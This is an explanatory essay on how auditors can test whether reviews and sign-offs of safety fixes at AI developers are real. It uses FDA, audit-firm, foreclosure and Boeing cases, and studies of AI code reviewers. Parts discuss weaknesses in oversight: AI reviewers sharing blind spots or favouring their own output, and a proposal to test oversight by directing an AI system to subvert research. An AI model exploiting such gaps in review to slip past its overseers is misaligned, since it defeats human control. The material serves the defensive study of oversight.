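Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs under deadlines it accepted in exchange for fees from drug makers. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a professor at Harvard, reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of others. The FDA found errors in his data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted missing four or five of the FDA's strongest safety warnings but said the agency had missed many itself. He published new figures of 15% of 88 drugs against 5% of 226. The 15% is about 13 drugs, so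 a few errors in either side's records could change the result substantially.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, extended the work to more years and more kinds of safety problem. They found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that these approvals led to more problems. Evidence from advisory committees suggested that deadlines might cut short the last stage of review, when officials discuss how to warn doctors and patients of the risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA. They argued that the 2012 study contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations, and that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant" once both were corrected.

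A later study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), supports Carpenter's finding that a link exists. It covers 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and reports 1.9 times as many safety events for those approved near a deadline (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). Some of these drugs were probably also in Carpenter's data, so this evidence is only partly independent. A link seems likely, but nobody has measured its size well.

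Judging reviews by their length can be misleading. In the same study, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, where more recent drugs with reviews of over 400 days needed their first safety action much sooner. This is probably because difficult drugs take longer to review and also cause more problems afterwards. An auditor who compared long and short reviews of safety fixes without allowing for difficulty could therefore wrongly conclude that longer reviews cause defects.

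### One company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

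The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. He et al. attribute only part of this increase to each developer's own use of AI, with a main estimate of 1.46 times. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times. There were therefore about twice as many pull requests per reviewer, and the typical pull request was also longer.

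| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | About 19% | About 84% |

People at the company reviewed more pull requests than before, but far too few to keep up with the growth in volume. If these shares and that growth cover the same months, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

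Waiting times followed the queue model. At the peak in 2025, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from first commit to completion. That figure later fell because the company let more changes bypass the queue, including through a system in which AI reviewed and automatically approved them. The reviewers had not become faster. For pull requests that received a human comment, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise.

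The engineers don't seem to have cheated by splitting their work into small pieces to reach the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. A closure target can therefore weaken review even if everyone works honestly towards it, because it measures output but not checking.

### Why revert rates stayed flat

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. If weaker review had let more bad changes through, that share should have risen. The merge rate also stayed roughly flat, falling from 91% to 85%, but this is poor evidence of quality because reviewers who approve changes without checking them also produce a high merge rate.

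Review may really have held up. The automated tools may have caught what people used to catch, or the missing human comments may have been mostly about style. But engineers only undo a bad change if somebody notices it, so

revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × share of faulty changes that someone notices and undoes

If 4% of changes are faulty and engineers notice and undo half of those, the revert rate is 2%. If 8% are faulty and engineers notice and undo a quarter, the rate is still 2%. Fewer people were reading the code at this company, so they quite possibly noticed a smaller share of the faults.

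After adjusting for how busy developers were, He and colleagues also found that those who merged their own pull request labelled as AI-written were no more likely to open a bug fix in the next week or two than a new feature. But the study counted only fixes by the same author, so it would miss any fault that a colleague fixed. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at April 2026 usage levels, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's list of known bugs, nobody can tell whether engineers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones.

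They also found that AI-written pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This doesn't show that engineers undid AI-written changes less often.

He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, and they don't rule out slower or hidden harms. That is reasonable for ordinary software, but a flat revert rate would be much weaker evidence for safety fixes. Users complain when a button is broken, but a model that still answers split requests looks normal until someone splits a request. To find out whether review is still as effective, an auditor would have to test random samples of the fixes that reviewers approved before and after the volume rose, using the same tests for both.

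### Other evidence on AI-assisted work

Research on open-source projects in 2026 is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Reviewers approved this work faster and with less scrutiny when it came from people with little responsibility for the code than when it came from core members. They did the opposite with purely human work. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones, though all five agents' work was merged faster.

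Review can become shallower overall even when AI-written changes draw more comments than others. At the company in the study by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests also drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. Meanwhile, the share of all pull requests with a human comment fell by almost half. Reviewers may give an AI-written change slightly more attention than a comparable one, yet have much less time for both than before. Comment counts also need to exclude those written by bots, which made up about half of the total at that company.

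*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. The rate of comments was far lower still for accounts run by fleets of automated agents. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because AI tools may write wordier code, which would lower the number of comments per line even if reviewers discussed every decision as carefully as before.

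The evidence from inside AI developers is mostly what employees say. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." His colleague roon thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, placed his company at a stage of AI adoption where people step in only for exceptions. These remarks are about research and engineering in general, and a team that fixes safety defects might be more careful. Still, they give an auditor good reason to ask the reviewers of such fixes what they read before they sign.

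Anthropic and OpenAI have reported how much their staff produce with AI and how often people have to intervene in its work, but Bodkin and colleagues note that none of these measures shows whether staff understand what they approve. Neither company has said what level of any of these figures would make it slow down. Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" requires a person to approve the result, but a person can do so without understanding it.

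### Ways to protect review time

#### More time or fewer items

The obvious remedy is to give each reviewer fewer items. For patents, Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, summarises estimates that doubling examiners' time would cost $660 million but save more than $490 million in lawsuits, more than $110 million in challenges before the patent office's own board, and around $300 million through fewer rounds of examination for applicants. These are projections from the measured effects of time pressure, so they are less reliable than a trial would be. They suggest that even a very expensive increase in review time can pay for itself if mistakes are costly enough.

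Limiting the daily workload to reduce tiredness achieves much less. barfblog's *Improving food inspections through effective scheduling* discusses a cap on inspections per day. If each further inspection yields 3.2% fewer violations, cutting an inspector's day from four inspections to three would raise the average number of violations found per inspection by less than 2%, and the agency would need a third more inspectors to cover the same establishments. Scheduling the riskiest visits first each day would cost almost nothing. An AI developer could likewise schedule the review of its most dangerous fixes first.

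Neither kind of limit guarantees that reviewers use the time well. A reviewer with 45 minutes can still approve the fix after reading only the summary.

#### Limits on intake

A cap on reviews also creates a backlog unless the developer controls how many fixes arrive. A team that can review 200 fixes a week has an average queue of 99 when 198 arrive each week but only 9 when 180 arrive, so turning away 18 fixes a week removes most of the wait. The developer could limit each engineer to three unreviewed fixes at a time. Engineers who reach the limit would have a reason to test their own work more thoroughly or help with reviews. Some of the overloaded maintainers in Project Glasswing made a similar request when they asked for reports to come more slowly. Limiting arrivals keeps real defects open for longer, so urgent fixes need an exemption, and the auditor should check whether engineers label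 more fixes urgent once the limit applies.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of limit, the comprehension audit. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they couldn't, they would have to stop developing it, and stop any release that depends on it, until they could. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release. The auditors would examine only a sample, so the method could work even when nobody has time to question everyone.

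This is still a proposal, although Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. The proposal would suit software fixes better than fixes to a model's behaviour. The proposed rules don't require staff to explain the root causes of what a model does, because nobody in the industry can. An engineer could therefore explain very well how she retrained the model on split requests, and the model might still answer them.

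#### Sorting by risk

Reviewers can spend more time on some fixes than on others. With 150 hours for 600 fixes, they could spend an hour on each of the 100 riskiest and an hour on each of 20 drawn at random from the other 500. That leaves 30 hours for the remaining 480, or just under four minutes each. Four minutes is too short for a review, so reviewers should record in the register that those 480 were not reviewed, instead of entering the same approval for all 600.

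The 20 random fixes test whether the developer is sorting its fixes correctly. If several turn out to be dangerous or faulty, the developer has been sending the wrong fixes down the quick route. He et al. also recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The company they studied may have had good reasons for letting some changes bypass its reviewers, but the shift still halved the share of changes that received a human comment.

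#### Automated first checks

Having a machine reject obviously bad fixes before a person sees them has few drawbacks, but it saves little time. If it rejects 60 of the 600, the reviewers have 16.7 minutes for each of the rest instead of 15. Reviewers save much more time only if they skip the fixes that the machine has passed, and then the developer depends on the machine to catch every fault in them. Researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers, according to He and colleagues. It also matters whether the machine and the person who signs off after it would miss the same faults, and counting their approvals won't show this.

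A sensible arrangement is to let the automated check reject any fix but not approve high-risk fixes on its own, and to retest a random sample of the other fixes it passes.

### What an auditor can measure

An auditor can't watch every review, but most ticket systems record who opened a fix, when, and what they did with it. The most useful figures are the minutes spent per review, the share of fixes that drew an objection, and the share of approved fixes that later proved faulty. The auditor should plot each figure against the number of fixes that arrived that week. In this invented example, the auditor has a year of records and has retested a random sample of 60 approved fixes from each group of weeks.

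| Fixes submitted that week | Weeks | Median minutes per review | Fixes that drew an objection | Faulty on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 250 | 14 | 41 | 11% | 3 of 60 |
| 250 to 450 | 20 | 24 | 8% | 7 of 60 |
| Over 450 | 18 | 13 | 4% | 13 of 60 |

Better work by the engineers does not explain the falling objection rate, because retests showed that more of the fixes approved in the busiest weeks were faulty. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 3 against 13 less than 2% of the time.

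The auditor should retest fixes rather than wait for complaints, for the same reason that a flat revert rate proves little. Review time should count only the minutes spent working on a fix. The time between opening and approving a fix includes lunch, meetings and nights, and it can rise while attention falls. A reviewer who knows she is being timed can also leave the ticket open while she does something else. Busy weeks often come just before a release, when the fixes may be harder, so the auditor should compare fixes of the same kind and severity.

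An auditor can plant faults that are equally hard to catch every week, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others to test oversight at AI developers in roughly this way, by directing an AI system to subvert research and seeing whether anyone catches it. For safety fixes, the auditor could slip 20 faulty ones into the queue in quiet weeks and 20 in busy weeks. Someone would need to withdraw any that the reviewers approved before those fixes reached users. If the reviewers catch 17 in the quiet weeks and 9 in the busy ones, volume is very probably the reason. Repeating the test at several volumes would show roughly how many fixes a week the team can handle before its reviews get worse, and the developer could set its intake limit just below that number.

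## Why several signatures can amount to one check

A developer worried about hurried reviewers may ask for more signatures on each fix, so that later signers can catch faults that earlier ones missed. Extra signatures help only if the later signers check the fix themselves, and an approval record seldom shows whether they did.

### What each signature should attest

Suppose four people sign the fix for the split request.

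| Signer | What the signature should attest |
|---|---|
| Engineer | I made this change to remove the recorded defect, and these are all the tests I ran, including the ones that failed |
| Reviewer | I tried to bring the defect back by routes the engineer had not tried, and these are my results |
| Safety lead | The results meet the pass rule we set beforehand, and the remaining risk is acceptable |
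| Executive | I know what risk remains, and I answer for releasing the model with it |

Only the reviewer has tested someone else's work. The safety lead judges the results, and the executive takes responsibility, which matters but won't reveal a fault that the reviewer missed. A developer that describes this fix as "checked by four people" is therefore wrong, because only one of them checked it independently.

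The register should record what each person did. If it shows only "approved" beside four names, each signer can assume that the others checked more thoroughly.

### The calculation

Now suppose the developer really does have three reviewers test each fix, and each of them misses 20% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, the share of bad fixes that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

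If the second and third reviewers only follow the first, the share is 20%, the same as with one reviewer. The table shows this case and some less extreme ones for 500 bad fixes.

| How the three reviewers work | Share that gets through | Out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 0.8% | 4 |
| The second and third each follow the first half the time | 7.2% | 36 |
| All work alone, but find the same fixes hard | About 10% | 51 |
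| The second and third always follow the first | 20% | 100 |
| The same, and the first relaxes because others will check | 40% | 200 |

In the second row, the first reviewer misses 20% of bad fixes. Each later reviewer then misses the same fix 60% of the time, 50% by following the earlier reviewers and 10% by checking the fix and failing to spot the problem. The share is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6.

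The third row is the easiest to overlook because these reviewers never talk to each other. Suppose four in five bad fixes are easy to catch and each of three reviewers misses 5% of those, while the rest are hard and each reviewer misses 80%. Each reviewer misses 20% of bad fixes overall, but about half of the hard ones get past all three, which is about 10% of all bad fixes. Adding a fourth reviewer of the same kind would only cut that to 8%, while adding a specialist who missed 20% of the hard ones would cut it to 2%.

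In the last row, the first reviewer has become careless and misses 40%, which makes the chain worse than one careful person working alone.

### Where dependence comes from

If the three reviewers all rely on the engineer's summary to save time, they share its gaps, so they may all overlook the possibility of splitting the request across five messages.

Deference has a similar effect. A junior reviewer who sees that the head of safety has already signed needs some courage to object. The developer can reduce this pressure with almost no extra effort by hiding earlier verdicts from each reviewer until they have recorded their own.

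People also assume that someone else has checked. The reviewer may leave the chemistry to the safety lead, who believes the reviewer has asked a chemist. Neither is lazy, and each could give a sensible-sounding account of the process.

A shared deadline or manager affects every reviewer in the sign-off chain. If the model ships on Friday, they are all short of time on Thursday. If they all report to the manager who promised the release, they also share a reason to approve the fix. Reviewers from different departments may therefore be less independent than they look on an organisation chart.

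### BF Borgers

The American audit firm BF Borgers went from 80 stock-market clients in 2019 to 168 in 2021. Each audit needed approval from an engagement quality reviewer, a second accountant who checks the work of the partner in charge. PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) found one partner responsible for 147 audits and two quality reviewers responsible for 103 and 74. Neither of the two people who did nearly all the quality reviews appeared to know enough for the job. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in all ten audits they examined, and in each the quality reviewer had missed problems in an area of significant risk. (The inspectors chose audits partly for risk, so the ten don't represent the rest.)

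The quality reviewers all recorded their approvals through one shared account, under the initials "DA". Partners in charge of audits could use the account too, so a partner could have approved his own work as "DA" and the file would have looked the same. The PCAOB published these criticisms of the firm's quality control, which it may do only if the firm fails to address them within 12 months.

The SEC (2024), the US markets regulator, found that staff at the audit firm BF Borgers had copied papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new work. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and approvals that the firm's owner, Benjamin Borgers, and a quality reviewer never gave. At least 75% of the clients' filings over two and a half years relied on work that broke the audit standards. According to the law firm Debevoise (2024), a single employee entered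 the sign-offs of the staff auditor, the partner and the quality reviewer within seconds. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* adds that Borgers had supplied the usernames, and that at least 1,625 filings and disclosures had no quality reviewer.

Under the calculation, this chain had three signatures but no checks. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accept permanent suspensions from practising before the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings.

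### Mass-signed foreclosure affidavits

The signing scandal that led to the foreclosure file review involved real people who signed their own names. In many US states a bank has to go to court to foreclose, and courts routinely decided these cases from written evidence. This included affidavits in which a bank employee swore to personal knowledge of the debt and a notary certified the signature.

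The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) counted 809,000 foreclosure documents signed at the bank in two years, though its data were incomplete. The ten busiest signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000. One manager signed 8,884 in July 2010. Even if she had done nothing else for 21 eight-hour working days, she would have had 68 seconds for each document.

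The bank had several layers of review, but hardly anyone checked the facts. A vice president said her department checked documents for formatting and spelling. Quality-control staff made sure the name stamps were straight and legible. Notaries certified signatures they had not witnessed, and one said the bank expected him to notarize 75 to 80 documents an hour. A manager testified that she trusted the figures because the vice president in charge of foreclosures had told her that someone had verified them. Staff in India had that task, but none of the employees who testified could explain how those staff did it.

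The facts behind these signatures were not necessarily wrong. Federal auditors recalculated seven affidavits and found interest errors of $16 to $470, but the unpaid principal matched the bank's insurance claim in all seven. GAO reports that regulators did not find widespread cases of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead. Likewise, a safety fix may be sound even if someone signed it off without checking it, but that signature gives the auditor no more evidence than if nobody had signed.

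### Boeing's delegated inspectors

Since 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run a programme that lets manufacturers' employees do some of its work. At Boeing, these employees inspected finished aircraft and issued airworthiness certificates on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid their salaries. The FAA resumed issuing the certificates itself for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. FAA managers thought these employees were most likely to come under undue pressure at the final inspection, because the certificate is the last step before delivery.

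An outside regulator should be a separate check. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA often could not tell whether Boeing's corrective actions had dealt with the cause of a problem. Boeing blamed repeated violations at one supplier on "institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset". The FAA accepted this explanation at least three times, along with corrective actions that changed inspections but not the supplier's culture.

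Boeing also closed a finding about inspections without making sure that the inspections took place. A first article inspection compares an early part from a production line with its design, to check that the line can make it correctly. In 2013 Boeing found that a supplier of 787 fuselage sections was not following the rules for these inspections on other parts. Boeing accepted the supplier's changes and closed the finding in December 2014. Nearly two years later, the supplier did its first such inspection of a fuselage section, on the 534th it had made. Neither that inspection nor the next two showed that the section met its design. Only one of the plane's seven fuselage sections had a successful first article inspection on record, and it was also the only one with no reported manufacturing errors. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had realised this.

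In August 2023 FAA officials asked to restore Boeing's certificate powers, and the official who drafted the request cited steady improvement in quality. The DOT Office of Inspector General analysed the same official's data on the 737 and found that inspections turned up nearly three more issues each in July 2023 than in December 2020. The rise doesn't prove that the planes got worse, because inspectors may have become better at finding issues, but it doesn't support a claim of improvement. The managers behind the request also didn't know about open investigations into pressure on Boeing's inspectors. The FAA had closed only 14 of the 34 allegations of such pressure under review, after an average of 335 days. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when a door plug blew out of a new 737 in flight in January 2024.

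After Boeing presented its plan for improvement that year, the head of the FAA promised to make sure the company's fixes "are effective". The inspector general's audit ended in August 2024, too early to test that promise. The FAA agreed to all 16 of the audit's recommendations, and the inspector general listed them as "resolved but open". Here "resolved" means only that the FAA had proposed suitable actions and dates.

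### Overload, fraud and conflicts of interest

A developer whose sign-off chain is weak needs to know why, because extra reviewers would help with overload but do little about fraud. The PCAOB thought that the growth in clients might explain some of the deficiencies at BF Borgers, but the growth can't explain why one employee signed as three people. Very heavy workloads also occur without such forgery. Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* mentions a quality reviewer at the firm Marcum who had 118 clients, and a partner at Withum who worked about 100 hours a week for two weeks.

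Overload is only part of the explanation at Bank of America too. The manager who trusted the vice president might not have checked the documents even with an hour for each, because she thought her job was to find the sticker marked "Sign Here". At Boeing, an inspector with plenty of time would still have worked for a company that wanted the plane delivered.

An auditor can often tell whether the cause is overload, a conflict of interest or fraud. Overloaded reviewers should catch more bad fixes in quiet weeks. Reviewers with a conflict of interest will go on approving bad fixes even then, especially the ones holding up a release. Fraud tends to leave impossible records, such as an approval from someone who was on a plane. The causes can occur together, because a firm that has taken on far more work than it can do has a strong motive to fake some of it.

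### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer can read all 600 fixes from a busy week in full. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people who review AI-written code end up approving it without real scrutiny, because the code looks right, the tests pass and checking it properly takes too much effort. It proposes that an independent AI agent review the code, and that people step in only when the agent is unsure or the change is risky. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) describes two programmers who are already close to this. Steinberger lets agents review and reads little code himself, while Ronacher uses OpenAI's Codex for reviews but also does his own.

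The proposal is a good way to handle volume, but it depends heavily on the reviews being independent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family share their training and their blind spots, so together they miss nearly as much as one of them alone. The paper offers no measurements of its own, but studies of other tasks have found many shared errors.

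*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On one set of tests, two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, despite having no publicly stated connection. A reviewer from a different company is therefore not always independent. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so switching to better models for both writing and review could leave fewer mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

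*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, which seems to favour letting any single objection stop a fix, but someone would then have to investigate every false alarm from 15 reviewers. All 15 models were wrong on the remaining 1.6%, and even that is a sign of shared error. If each model independently got half the questions wrong, all 15 would fail together only about once in 33,000 questions.

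*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models shared some errors and were confident in them. That comparison covers only 46 questions, and at least one of its results could be due to chance. All these studies used questions with set answers. Two models that choose the same wrong option in a law exam won't necessarily overlook the same flaw in a safety fix, so nobody can convert the 87% into a miss rate for reviewers.

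A model may also overrate its own work. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites earlier findings that leading models recognise and favour their own output, and that the better they recognise it, the stronger the bias. Some of this preference may be justified, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model compared with a much weaker one can be right to prefer its own answers every time. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no such bias in how four models responded to corrections to their own drafts when a program had verified that the corrections were right. The bias is clearest when a model judges the quality of free-form text.

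For safety fixes, this suggests trusting an AI reviewer more when it can run a decisive test, such as trying to download the model with a contractor's account. The split request is harder to review because the reviewer has to judge whether a set of chemistry answers is dangerous when combined. If the same model wrote those answers, the developer should have another model or a chemist judge them.

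An AI reviewer's instructions can also affect its verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that a prompt that rewarded longer answers could flip the preferences of two small AI judges, though judgments about code repairs were fairly robust. An auditor should read the AI reviewer's instructions and check that it receives the original finding and not just the writer's account of the fix. Any human reviewer should record a verdict before seeing the AI's, so that they don't simply follow an AI verdict of "no issues found".

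### How an auditor tests a chain

#### Records and interviews

The approval log is the easiest place to start. The auditor compares the time each reviewer spent with the size of the change. Four minutes may be enough to review a one-line permission change, but it is suspicious for a retraining run with 300 test conversations.

The time between signatures is more direct evidence of dependence. If the third signature usually follows the second within a minute, the third signer did no testing in between. She may have tested the fix earlier, so the auditor asks for her test results.

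The auditor also counts approvals by day. If a developer approves 400 fixes in a quarter of 63 working days, that averages about 13 every two days. If 90 fall on the last two days before a release, the auditor should retest more of those. The sample should also include nights and weekends. FAA inspectors rarely looked at work outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times.

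Counting each approver's objections is useful, but the auditor has to allow for the approver's place in the chain. Suppose one fix in ten is bad and three independent approvers each catch 80% of the bad fixes that reach them. The first should object to about 32 fixes in 400, so no objections at all would be strong evidence of poor checking. Fewer than one in 200 of the fixes that reach the third approver are bad, so she could check 400 of them carefully and still have a 24% chance of finding nothing to object to.

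The auditor interviews each signer separately and asks what they checked and what they thought the others had checked. If the reviewer and the safety lead each say the other tests long conversations, nobody is testing them. These interviews need to be private. Bank of America's lawyers stopped employees from answering some questions, and the HUD Office of Inspector General learned of the team in India only when employees testified under oath. An auditor hired by an AI developer can't compel testimony, so the contract should guarantee private interviews and let the auditor report any refusal.

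#### Retests and planted faults

The auditor next reperforms the checks on a random sample of approved fixes, which shows how often the sign-off chain approved a bad one. It doesn't show whether the reviewers would notice a bad fix, because even careless reviewers approve few bad fixes when the engineers make few mistakes.

The auditor can test that by planting faults. With senior management's permission, the auditor adds 40 fixes known to be bad to the normal queue, in a copy of the system that can't release anything to users. Someone outside the sign-off chain keeps the list of planted fixes. The auditor also gives each of the three reviewers a second, equally difficult set of 40 to judge alone, with no names or earlier verdicts attached.

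Suppose three reviewers, working alone, each miss 8 of the 40 fixes, or 20%. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same fix about 0.3 times in 40. If they all miss the same 4, that is far too many to be chance, so they have a blind spot in common. If 8 get past all three in the normal queue, that suggests the reviewers also follow one another. But the difference between 4 and 8 could be chance, and the auditor would need about 200 fixes in each set to have a good chance of confirming a difference of that size.

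An auditor can check how often two reviewers, human or AI, miss the same faults with a measure adapted from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). The paper divides the number of cases in which both models gave the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one was wrong. For planted faults, the auditor would divide the number both reviewers missed by the number at least one missed. Two independent reviewers who each miss 20% of the faults would score about 11%, and two who always miss the same faults would score 100%.

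### Fast reviewers

Reviewers may argue that such tests count against people who are good at their jobs. Someone who has seen fifty faulty permission changes may need only three minutes to judge the next one. She may also rarely object because the engineers know her standards and work carefully before sending her anything.

Sign-off records usually only help the auditor decide which reviews to check. The exceptions are impossible records, such as three people's signatures from one keyboard within seconds. To find out whether a fast reviewer is also a good one, somebody has to repeat her work. Suppose the auditor retests 60 random approvals from a reviewer who takes four minutes per fix and 60 of similar difficulty from a colleague who takes forty, and finds three faulty fixes in the first set and four in the second. These results give no reason to slow her down. If she also catches as many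 of the planted faults as he does, the auditor should ask her how she reviews fixes so quickly.
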